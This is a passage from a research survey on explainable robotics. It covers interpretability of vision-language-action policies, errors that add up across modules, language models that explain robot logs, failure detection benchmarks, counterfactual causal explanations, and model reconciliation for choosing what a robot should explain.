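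Researchers can name a language model's features by reading the passages that activate them, but a VLA outputs movements, so its features are harder to name. Jin and colleagues therefore picked out key moments in the path of the robot's hand, grouped the ones that recurred, such as grasps and releases, and searched for features whose activity changed at those moments. In OpenVLA, switching off the top features one at a time cut average success from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features made no difference. In π0.5, switching off single features in the vision-language half had almost no effect, but switching off nearly any highly ranked feature in the other half, the action expert, brought success close to zero. An engineer can conclude from this that the action expert is fragile, but can't tell what the features mean.

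Gentler changes worked better. Strengthening one feature by half made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and strengthening another added 7.2 centimetres on a second task, without causing any failures. One of these two features had come from the random sample, so the ranking had missed it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Grant and colleagues had a related difficulty with their own autoencoders: depending on the model, switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because the policy spreads a concept over several features. An explanation that named one feature as the cause would often be wrong.

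*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this spreading by letting each feature occupy several dimensions instead of one. A hand's position, for instance, varies in three dimensions, and an ordinary autoencoder splits it into several features. To compare the two kinds of feature, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited the activations for the object's name so that the robot would choose a different object. The robot completed the redirected task in 93.3% of 60 trials with the new features and 75.0% with ordinary ones. The researchers did not change the camera images or the instruction, so a robot that explained its choice by repeating its instruction would have named the wrong object.

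The same researchers found a feature in π0.5 that became active when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and traced it to the training data. They then retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the parts of the demonstrations in which the feature was active, about 1.4% of the data. When someone closed the gripper before a grasp, the retrained robot took several times as long to reopen it, but it still completed all 20 ordinary trials. This comes close to a tested explanation of why the original robot reopens its gripper promptly, which is that certain demonstrations taught it to.

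That answer is for an engineer deciding what to put in the next round of training. Engineers can already use other findings too, such as Grant and colleagues' suggestion that the fault is probably in the action expert when an arm moves decisively to the wrong place, and in the vision-language half when it never settles into a movement. A feature number doesn't help a householder who asks why the robot brought a banana instead of an apple. The redirection experiment hints at an answer such as "I took the target to be the banana", backed by evidence that changing this part of the activations changes the choice. To give that answer, a robot would need features with reliable names and a way to find the relevant ones during ordinary use. In the experiment, an automated search selected them in advance for each pair of objects. The steering studies also measured success, distance and paths, not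 whether anyone understood the robot better.

For now, only the written trace gives users something they could read. A manufacturer could make it more trustworthy by editing traces before the robot's release, as Karnik and colleagues did, to test which kinds of statement affect its movements, and then letting the robot voice only those kinds. A robot running DeepThinkVLA might then name the object it was reaching for, but it would need a gripper sensor to report whether it was holding anything.

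## Explaining from uncertain sensors and many separate modules

A robot builds its world model from noisy sensors, so the model can be mistaken or out of date. If a gripper sensor is wrong, for example, a robot that faithfully reports the reading will say something false. Explainable robotics inherited this problem from robotics. Explaining a robot's behaviour is also difficult because the behaviour comes from several modules, such as perception, localisation (working out where the robot is), planning and navigation, and each holds only part of the information an explanation needs. These difficulties remain even when engineers can read every line of the software.

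### Faithful to the robot, false about the room

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and when it comes near an object, the robot offers to complete an action such as a grasp. It offers only actions whose preconditions hold in its world model. If the world model lists an open microwave as closed, the robot won't offer to put a mug inside. If the user asks why, it will answer that the microwave is closed. This answer is faithful, because that entry did block the action, but anyone looking at the microwave can see that the explanation is false.

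A language model finds the answer by picking out the object and the action in the user's question and checking them against the robot's stored information. It checks, in a fixed order, whether the object is in the database of things the robot can recognise, whether the action is available after all, whether the object is in the current world model, and whether a missing precondition blocks the action. The user can then disagree ("But the microwave is open!"), and the system overwrites the entry. Model reconciliation therefore works in both directions, because the user can also correct the robot's model. If the robot has overlooked an object, a vision-language model searches the camera image for it and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view.

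Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each on a digital copy of the robot. The system was right every time about objects missing from the world model, 78.8% of the time about unmet preconditions, and 78.1% of the time about how to move the wheelchair. A vision-language model that had the camera image but not the robot's stored models did considerably worse, as one would expect, since a picture of an open microwave can't show that the robot has recorded it as closed. Many mistakes about preconditions came from odd names in the database, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. A dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92.4%. The scores average the judgements of one author and of the language model that wrote the answers, although the two agreed closely.

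Letting the user correct the robot works when the user can see the microwave. But the person with dementia in the Cardiff scenario might replace a correct entry with a wrong one. If a mistake could hurt someone, a care robot would need to check the correction with its own sensors or with a caregiver before acting on it.

### How errors add up

Take a robot that explains, "I didn't bring your cup because the kitchen door was closed." This depends on speech recognition (the person asked for the cup), localisation (the robot was at the kitchen), perception (the door was closed) and planning (there was no other way in). If each of the four modules is right 95% of the time and they err independently, the chance that all four are right is

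$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$

So about 81% of such explanations rest on no error. With ten modules the figure falls to 60%. For 95% of explanations to rest on no error with four modules, each module would have to be right 98.7% of the time. The share of true explanations will differ somewhat from these figures, because some errors don't matter, such as a position estimate that is a few centimetres out, and the software that writes the explanation can add errors of its own.

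The share of explanations free of error depends on how often the modules' errors coincide. If the four modules each err 5% of the time but never at the same time, 80% of explanations are free of error. If they always err together, 95% are. Real modules are probably somewhere in between, because glare on one camera can spoil both localisation and the view of the door, and a planner that starts from a wrong position will produce a wrong plan. More explanations may then be free of error than the 81% expected if errors were independent, but the remaining errors are harder to catch. Two door detectors that each err 5% of the time will both be wrong on only 0.25% of occasions if their errors are independent, but if their errors always coincide, the second detector is useless as a check.

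### HEXAR: sending the question to the right module

One way to limit these errors is to base each explanation on as few modules as possible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) does this for a TIAGo robot that fetches things and delivers messages in a home. It adds a set of explainers to an existing robot, each responsible for one module, and a selector that chooses which one answers. An earlier review by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded that existing explanation systems could not yet cover the full complexity of a robot's behaviour.

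The explainers use different methods. The planning explainer gives a language model the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each step. The navigation explainer gives a language model the navigation logs after a filter has removed repetitive lines. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to work out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed. The robot also recommends pizzas, and its explainer for these recommendations uses LIME, a common technique that ranks inputs (here, ingredients) by their influence on a decision. The speech explainer has a fixed sentence for the only failure it covers, running out of time.

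Users don't need to know which modules exist, because the selector chooses an explainer for them. When a user whose coffee hasn't arrived asks "What happened?", the selector looks up the last plan and the status of each step. If a step failed, the selector sends the question to the explainer for that step's module. If the plan was invalid, it sends the question to the planner's explainer. If nothing failed, a language model chooses an explainer from the wording of the question, for example when someone asks why the robot moves so slowly.

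Love and colleagues created 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's way, a person who refuses to help, and a charger that disables navigation. They recorded each situation three times on the physical robot, with variations, and asked three questions about each recording, for a total of 180 explanations per method. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the same logs and settings, and with a version that ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge their answers.

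| Method | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Named the cause and said nothing false | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |

The merged version named the cause nearly as often as HEXAR, but it often added false information. When the robot couldn't move because it was charging, both gave that reason, but only the merged version also reported a nonexistent fault in the plan. Most of these additions came from the planner's explainer, which reported problems in sound plans. HEXAR avoided them by not using that explainer, and its selector chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases.

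These results probably make HEXAR look better than it is. The researchers caused each problem on purpose and recorded one root cause for it, so a single explainer could always give the whole answer. In an ordinary home, poor localisation might take the robot to the wrong spot, where it then fails to see the person it wanted to ask for help, and no single explainer could explain both failures. HEXAR allows several explainers to answer together, but the test didn't use this. The 20 situations include uncertain perception, such as a person whom the robot detects only briefly, but none in which the robot was confident and wrong, such as mistaking a coat stand for a person. Three of the researchers judged the explanations themselves, though without knowing which method had produced them.

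### Language models that read the logs

Many developers would find the single language model more convenient because it needs no special explainers. According to an estimate in *ROS Help Desk* (2025), 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024, over 915,000 machines, contained software from the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS programs write log messages in something close to English. ROS Help Desk gives these messages to a language model. It also gives the model camera and laser data, processed so that the model can connect a sensor anomaly with a failure.

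In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), several language models answered questions about which parts of a robot's software exchange messages, and 97.9% of their answers were correct. Of the 300 wrong answers, 297 were to one type of yes-or-no question. The models only had to read a complete written description of the connections correctly. Explaining a robot's behaviour is harder because a log is incomplete and mostly irrelevant to any one question. This probably accounts for much of the 28% rate of false statements in the HEXAR comparison.

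How much a language model invents when explaining a robot's behaviour also depends on how that behaviour is presented to it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model invented far less when given the path of decisions that led to an action. When given states instead, it sometimes invented more than when it had no information about the behaviour, apparently because a model with no information makes more cautious statements. The rate of invention did not correlate significantly with how well the model predicted the agent's next action, so developers can't take good predictions as evidence that the explanations are true.

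Extra training on failures doesn't reliably help either. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to explain robot failures can specialise in particular camera views and tasks, and that they hallucinated explanations in unfamiliar environments.

### How robots detect and explain their own failures

In 2023 Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song combined detection and explanation in a system called REFLECT. As Love and colleagues describe it, REFLECT summarises events from the robot's plan, colour and depth images, and sound recordings, then uses the summary to check whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, a language model explains what went wrong in the execution. If the robot achieved them all and the task still failed, the language model looks for a fault in the plan. An error in checking a subgoal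 therefore makes the language model look for the fault in the wrong place.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on such verdicts, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model recognises. Guessing scores 50%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. On 30 real-robot failures from REFLECT's data, Gemini recognised only 12, and the open model Gemma 4 recognised 22. RoboFAC recognised all 30, but in a different set it also mistook 28 of 30 successes for failures. The test left out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

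The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 60% on assembly tasks. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to label the attempt a success. In one REFLECT video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple never reappears, yet Gemma's reasoning included the claim that it was clearly visible in the bowl. More reasoning did not help, as Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong verdict and 1,464 before a right one. Cropping the image to the relevant part raised Gemini's score by 2.3 percentage points.

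A vote among the three strongest models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best of them alone. The vote should have reached about 82% if their errors had been independent, but the models were often wrong about the same attempts.

Other detectors monitor the policy while the robot is working. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that uses two signals. The first compares successive sequences of planned movements and is good at catching jerky motion. The second measures how far the policy's activations are from their normal range, and more often catches a robot that keeps retrying the same action. Only the two signals together were reliable across tasks.

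These signals can raise an alarm but don't give a reason. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built a monitor called MIND that attempts both. It gives names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the policy. A name counts only if it is accurate at least 90% of the time on new attempts. For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is on, how long it has been on and how often it switches. It combines these numbers into a score $s_t$ for each moment $t$, and a high score triggers the alarm. The score is a weighted sum, so it divides exactly into contributions:

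$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th recorded number, $w_j$ is its weight, and the bars mark averages over successful attempts. The largest terms show which features triggered the alarm. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly or started closing the gripper too early. If the feature for closing was on while the feature for being near the bowl was off, MIND reports that the policy started closing too early. A language model writes the report from the monitor's record alone.

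*MOON* (2026) reports on alarms in a different task, in which simulated robots follow written directions through buildings. The table shows how many failures the two systems caught.

| System and test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, physical arm, pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
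| *MOON*, R2R-CE routes | 56% | 13.0% |
| *MOON*, RxR-CE routes | 46% | 8.0% |

A low false-alarm rate can be misleading. On the R2R-CE navigation routes, 152 of the 527 alarms (29%) came in runs that would have succeeded, so a robot that explained every alarm would have explained a nonexistent failure in each of those cases. The alarms also came late, a median of 13 steps after the robot had gone off course. Tests on physical robots remain small. Besides the 19 attempts at the stove, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 50 runs in which an arm had to put an unfamiliar black cup in a box.

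MIND's explanations were much less reliable than its alarms. In simulation with OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the attempt matched the monitor's record, but the model named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. On the stove task, it was right in 3 of the 8 cases that the researchers could score. It mostly confused never grasping the lid with failing to put it down, because features for holding the lid briefly activated even when the robot's hand was empty. This is the microwave problem inside a learned policy, since the report matched the policy's internal state but that state was wrong about the lid.

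### Failures a robot cannot notice

A robot can notice a failure if some signal differs from what it would be in a success. For example, a skill may run out of time, the planner may find no route, or the policy may behave erratically. If a robot misunderstands a request and smoothly brings the wrong cup, all these signals look normal. Which failures a robot can notice depends partly on its sensors. Billard and colleagues point out that people combine sight, hearing and touch, while robots mostly rely on vision. Four of the FailBench sources include force or sound recordings, which might show that a peg had not gone in, but the 13 models used only images and the instruction.

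Even when a robot detects a fault, it may not be able to tell which one. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes how two different perception faults can trigger the same reliability test. It proposes predicting, for each possible fault, what the tests would show if the robot moved in a certain way. The robot could then choose a movement for which the predictions differ, much as a person tilts their head to see whether a spot is on their glasses or on the wall.

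People nearby may provide the missing signal. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023) argues that people react to robot failures in fairly predictable ways, through gaze, head movements, facial expressions and speech, often without saying that anything is wrong. One user who couldn't follow what a robot was doing only smiled and looked at it. A robot that recognised such reactions could offer an explanation before anyone asked, though its reading of them would also be uncertain.

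An easier improvement is for the robot to claim no more than it has measured when it explains itself. In one of the HEXAR situations, the robot finds nobody to help it. If it says "I didn't detect anyone in the kitchen" instead of "There was nobody in the kitchen", its explanation is true even if someone was standing behind the door, and the listener knows what to check.

### From a log to a cause

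A log shows what came before a failure, but that is not enough to identify the cause. For example, a log might record a low-light warning, then a poor position estimate, then a collision with a chair. At least two explanations fit this log. The poor estimate may have sent the robot into the chair, or the darkness may have both spoiled the estimate and hidden the chair from the camera, in which case a better estimate would not have prevented the collision.

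*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts robot explanations by the three levels of causal reasoning that Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns $P(y \mid x)$, how likely $y$ is when the robot observes $x$. Doing concerns $P(y \mid do(x))$, how likely $y$ is if something forces $x$ to happen. Imagining concerns what would have happened in this particular case if $x$ had been different. Of nine representative systems the paper lists, six reach the second level and three the third. Whether a poor estimate caused a collision is a third-level question, and answering it takes a counterfactual test in which someone reruns the episode with a good estimate and everything else unchanged.

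Such tests are simplest inside one module. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that explains its failures by solving the problem again under different conditions. When it found no way for a simulated robot to reach a water tap, it tried every combination of constraints and reported that the task would be feasible without the limit on movement between steps and with the target 0.15 metres away. In another case, it reported that it would have found the route the user expected with 30 seconds of computing time instead of 10.

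In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) extend the idea to a robot's decisions. A behaviour tree is a branching arrangement of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly. Their software builds a causal model from the tree and from what the designers know about each step. To answer "Why A and not B?", it sets a variable to a new value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and searches for changes that would have led to B. In their example, a robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The robot replies that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or below.

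They warn that a method without a causal model can mistake something that merely accompanies the real cause for the cause itself. If frustrated people also tend to answer slowly, such a method might identify the slow answer as the cause. The causal model only covers how the robot used its frustration estimate of 0.8, not whether that estimate was right. If the robot misread a tired face as frustrated, the explanation would still describe its decision correctly but would be wrong about the person.

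A counterfactual test also has to fit the purpose of the explanation. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, separate what is enough to reproduce a failure from what must change to avoid it. They study a simulated car that crashes on a track with a set of obstacles $N$. Let $O(S) = 1$ if the car crashes in the same way with only the obstacles in $S$ present. In slightly simplified notation, $A$ is a sufficient explanation if

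$O(A) = 1$

and $B$ is a necessary explanation if

$O(N \setminus B) = 0$

where in both cases no smaller part of the set would do. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, which might suggest moving obstacle 3. That doesn't help, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome. The definition only requires that the car no longer fail in the same way, so an engineer still has to check that it doesn't hit something else. Testing every combination of 20 obstacles would take over a million simulations, so the researchers use an approximate search.

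The same kind of backup can exist inside a policy, where it is harder to find. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, gives a toy example in which a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. Its acceleration is

$a_t = -2h_t(1 - s_t) + g_t, \qquad g_t = 4\max(0,\ 1 - v_t)$

where $v_t$ is its speed. The hazard signal $h_t$ is 1 when a person is in view, and it should make the robot brake. The suppressor $s_t$ blocks braking during a task and is always 1. The drive $g_t$ speeds the robot up whenever it falls below 1 metre per second. The robot never brakes, and after 1.7 seconds it is within 0.3 metres of the person, which counts as the failure.

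A simple way to test the suppressor is to set $s_t$ to 0 and run the episode again. The robot brakes, but the drive counteracts the braking until the two balance at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot still gets too close after 3.3 seconds. The suppressor therefore seems not to be a cause. Ko's solution, from the philosophical theory of actual causation, is to change the suppressor while holding the drive at 0, its value in the real incident. The robot then stops in time, so the suppressor counts as a cause, with a degree of responsibility of one half because the test had to control two components.

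Ko has not tried this on a real policy. It requires a simulator that can replay the incident exactly, and a search for backups among what may be millions of internal features. Holding the drive at 0 also creates a combination that the robot would never produce by itself, which weakens the conclusion. Still, the example shows why "braking was suppressed" would be a true explanation but a poor guide to repair. If an engineer fixed only the suppressor, the robot would still get too close to the person, 1.6 seconds later.

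## Choosing what to explain, when and to whom

Even a robot that has correctly identified the causes of an action can't recite all of them. If it takes the long way to a bedroom, the causes include its map, its battery level, every obstacle it detected and the rule it used to compare routes. The person asking may need only one. Setchi and colleagues list this selection as the first of their two research challenges. To select well, a robot needs some idea of what people ask, when they want an answer and what they already believe.

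### What people ask household robots

Most research in explainable robotics deals with why-questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, studied what else people would ask. They recruited 100 people online and showed each a random selection from 15 short videos and seven written scenarios. The videos, taken from robot demonstrations, showed tasks such as making tea, folding laundry and feeding a cat. The scenarios listed what a household robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote questions that they would want the robot to be able to answer about its behaviour, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

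This produced 1,893 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them. The table shows the four most common categories and the one participants rated most important.

| What the question is about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
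| The robot's abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |

Questions about possible problems had an average importance of 4.01, after adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories. The gap is less than half a point, though, and most of the videos showed robots succeeding at ordinary chores, so viewers had little reason to ask for a justification. One participant wrote, "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?", and someone whose own milk had been thrown away would probably care a good deal about the answer.

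The variety of the questions is better supported than their ranking. Many of them are about plain facts, which a robot can supply only if it recorded them. If it didn't record the cooking temperature, a language model answering for it may invent a figure. Developers therefore start choosing what a robot can explain when they decide what it should log.

What a robot should explain also depends on the person and the situation. Among participants with little experience of robots, 23.3% of questions were about details of the task, compared with 15.7% among the more experienced, who asked more about possible problems. Details made up 36% of the questions about the written scenarios but only 16% of those about the videos, where people could see what had happened. A robot that reports to its owner in the evening may therefore need to give mostly facts, which a person who works beside it has already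 seen.

### When people want an explanation

Wachowiak and colleagues asked people for questions, so their dataset doesn't show when people would have asked unprompted. In earlier work, the same group classified the situations in which users want an explanation. Many began with an unexpected event or a breakdown in the interaction, such as an error, the robot's uncertainty, or a poor way of doing the task.

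Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured the effect of surprise directly. They gave 33 volunteers from universities a picture of a kitchen and descriptions of a robot doing something unexpected in it. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table with the cups, but it first drives to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

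Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, so one more point would raise an even chance to 77%. The estimate is rough, because it is based on 120 answers and the analysis seems to treat them as if they came from 120 different people. The direction is believable, since it agrees with the group's earlier work and with common sense.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action. The highest-rated explanation, at 4.38 out of 5, gave the key facts behind the decision, which in this scenario would include the robot's inability to open the dishwasher while holding cups. Adding an unnecessary action to this explanation lowered the rating to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only the robot's goal or only an action scored below 1.6. Including too much information thus lowered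 ratings much less than leaving out the relevant fact. But participants were rating written sentences, and a person who has to listen to a long list while cooking may be less patient.

Wang and colleagues used these results to design a robot that decides when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists explains everything once. It can also keep separate lists for different people, so that the person who ordered the cleaning doesn't hear why the robot is going to the kitchen, but somebody else does.

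This takes little computation, but it assumes that a sequence of actions explained once never needs explaining again. Suppose the robot once explained that it opened the dishwasher first because its hands would be full later. If it does the same thing next week because it has misread the instruction, the sequence is already on the list and the robot stays silent. The user needs a way to ask for an explanation at any time, whether or not the robot predicts they will be surprised.

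### How a robot's appearance changes what people expect to hear

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) studied whether people expect a different kind of explanation from a robot that looks human. Each of 180 people in the UK saw a picture of one of three robots and wrote the explanations they would expect it to give for ten household actions. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm, scores about 10 out of 100 on a standard scale of human-likeness. The small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, scores 97.

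Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as perceiving, knowing or wanting. By this measure, 64% of the explanations were anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Even the lowest figure is high, partly because the definition is broad. "The fridge was empty" counted as perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire, although people could say either about a machine without thinking it has a mind. The increase across the robots is more informative because the same rules applied to all three, but the correlation was weak (0.18) and the study was exploratory.

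Some of the smaller differences could matter to designers. People expected the more human-like robots to refer less often to a user's request, and the Toyota robot to talk more about scanning and sensors. Hardly anyone expected the robots to mention feelings, which appeared in four of the 1,800 explanations.

The study covers what people expected, which may not be what would help them. If Nadine said "I saw that you were tired", the explanation would match many listeners' expectations, but it might also lead them to overestimate what the robot can tell from a face. Kopecka and Such suggest that less anthropomorphic explanations might correct this impression, but didn't test the idea.

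### Correcting the listener's model

Robots often surprise people because a person's idea of the task differs from the robot's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for using these differences to choose what to explain. In its example, a Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. The tucking looks pointless to a person who doesn't know this. The person's model differs from the robot's in three places, but one correction, that driving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make sense of the plan.

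Let $M_R$ be the robot's model of the task. It contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Let $M_H$ be the person's version of the same things. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and is infinite if the plan can't work in that model. $C^*(M)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. The robot's plan needs explaining when

$C(\pi, M_R) = C^*(M_R) \quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi, M_H) > C^*(M_H)$

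In other words, the plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the person's. A complete explanation is a set of corrections $E$ such that

$C(\pi, M_H + E) = C^*(M_H + E)$

The robot looks for the smallest such set. Every correction must bring $M_H$ closer to $M_R$, a condition missing from the definition by Sakai and Nagai given earlier. This condition stops the robot from making up an explanation just to make the plan look sensible, but the corrections can still be false if $M_R$ is wrong about the world.

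Suppose a care robot has to take a blanket from the laundry to a bedroom, and a nurse sees it heading for the courtyard.

| Route | Minutes in the nurse's model | Minutes in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 2 | Impossible (locked door) |
| Dining room | 4 | 9 (crowded) |
| Courtyard | 6 | 6 |

The nurse expects the robot to use the main corridor. If the robot mentions only the locked door, the dining room looks best to the nurse at 4 minutes, and the robot's choice of the courtyard still looks like a mistake. If it mentions only the crowd, the corridor still looks best at 2 minutes. If it mentions both, the nurse would also choose the courtyard, which takes 6 minutes, over the crowded dining room, which takes 9. The smallest complete explanation is therefore "The corridor door is locked and the dining room is crowded."

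A short explanation can fail once the listener learns more. Suppose there is also a route over the upper floor, which the nurse thinks takes 8 minutes. A new passage would cut this to 5, but the lift is out of order, and the nurse doesn't know about the passage or the lift. The explanation works until a colleague mentions the passage, which makes the upper floor seem faster than the courtyard. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction from the robot's model can undo it. To make its explanation monotonic here, the robot would have to add that the lift is out of order.

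The robot can also save words by doing what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let it choose the plan and the explanation together. The plan must be the best one in the person's corrected model, and among such plans the robot minimises

$|E| + \alpha\,[\,C(\pi, M_R) - C^*(M_R)\,]$

where $|E|$ is the number of corrections and $\alpha$ sets how much lost efficiency matters. With the three routes in the table, the courtyard needs two corrections and wastes no time, so it scores 2. The dining room needs only the correction about the door, but it takes 3 minutes longer than necessary, so it scores $1 + 3\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than one third, the robot goes through the dining room. This would be a bad choice if the extra minutes stood for the risk of bumping into residents. Designers would do better to rule out such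 risks than to let a robot trade them for a shorter explanation.

The same researchers tested this trade-off on 27 people who played the commander of a search robot in a damaged building. The players had an outdated map. They earned points for judging correctly whether the robot's route was the best one, and lost a few if they asked for an explanation. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that fitted the outdated map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Players asked for explanations of those routes less often, but still about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the game's penalties, which encouraged caution, and partly to the fact that people aren't perfect planners. The second reason is a problem for the method, which assumes that a listener with the right facts can work out the best plan.

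The calculation can also be too slow for a conversation, since each candidate set of corrections creates a new planning problem. The 2017 program took between 1 and 45 seconds on six test problems when the two models differed in two places, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. Finding the smallest set also doesn't always settle what to say. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several sets may be equally small, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The care robot could rule out the corridor by saying either that the door is locked or that the robot has no key, but a nurse who carries a key would prefer to hear that the robot lacks one.

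*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead uses the user's question to add a constraint to the planning problem. If the nurse asks "Why not the dining room?", the planner can look for the best plan that uses the dining room, and the robot can report that it would take 9 minutes instead of 6. The robot needs to know which alternative the nurse has in mind, but it doesn't need to estimate everything the nurse believes. However, only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named an alternative.

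### Inferring the difference from the question

Model reconciliation in its original form assumes that the robot already has the person's model, in the same format as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues recognised that in practice a robot would have to learn it. The system Besch and colleagues built for the wheelchair-mounted arm discussed earlier infers the relevant difference between the user's model and the robot's from the user's question, without building a full model of the user. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, the user evidently believes that there is such a cup and that the robot has detected it.

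The system distinguishes four ways in which the user may be mistaken about what the robot knows or can do:

- The robot doesn't know this type of object at all, such as a toy pineapple.
- It knows the type but hasn't detected one here, such as a purple mug.
- Nobody has taught it the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It knows the action, but something blocks it at the moment. For example, it can't pour because it isn't holding the bottle.

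It also covers the case where nothing is wrong and the robot can do what the user wants. The distinctions are useful because different cases call for different responses. The user can move the wheelchair to give the camera a better view, or correct the robot about what it is holding. Teaching the robot a new object or action usually takes an expert.

The earlier accuracy figures come from the digital copy of the robot and are based on only 11 to 16 episodes for each kind of answer. The experimenters themselves ran two sequences of requests on the physical robot. The robot explained every problem correctly, and after the corrections in the second sequence it offered the blocked grasps again and carried them out. Nobody with a motor impairment took part. Besch and colleagues say the next step should be a user study of whether people find the explanations helpful.

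Their method is simpler than the formal one because it reports the first mismatch it finds, without checking whether correcting it would be enough. If the robot had neither detected the mug nor noticed that the microwave was open, the user would hear about the mug, fix that, and then have to ask again. This is tolerable when the robot performs one action at a time, but in the care-home example the nurse would hear about the locked door and still wonder about the dining room. Besch and colleagues intend to add explanations of why a longer plan is the best one.

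### Plausibility, and the trouble with false premises

Papagni and Sabine Koeszegi base their account of explanation on the conversation rather than the robot's model. They argue that researchers have no agreed rule for choosing which causes to mention, and that people trying to make sense of an event look for a plausible story more than an accurate one. An explanation therefore succeeds when the robot and the listener agree that it is plausible in their situation. A library robot can explain a recommendation by going through the borrower's past loans and other readers' reviews, but a rescue robot has to be brief without leaving out anything vital. Engineers can't fix in advance what counts as plausible, because the robot and the listener negotiate it.

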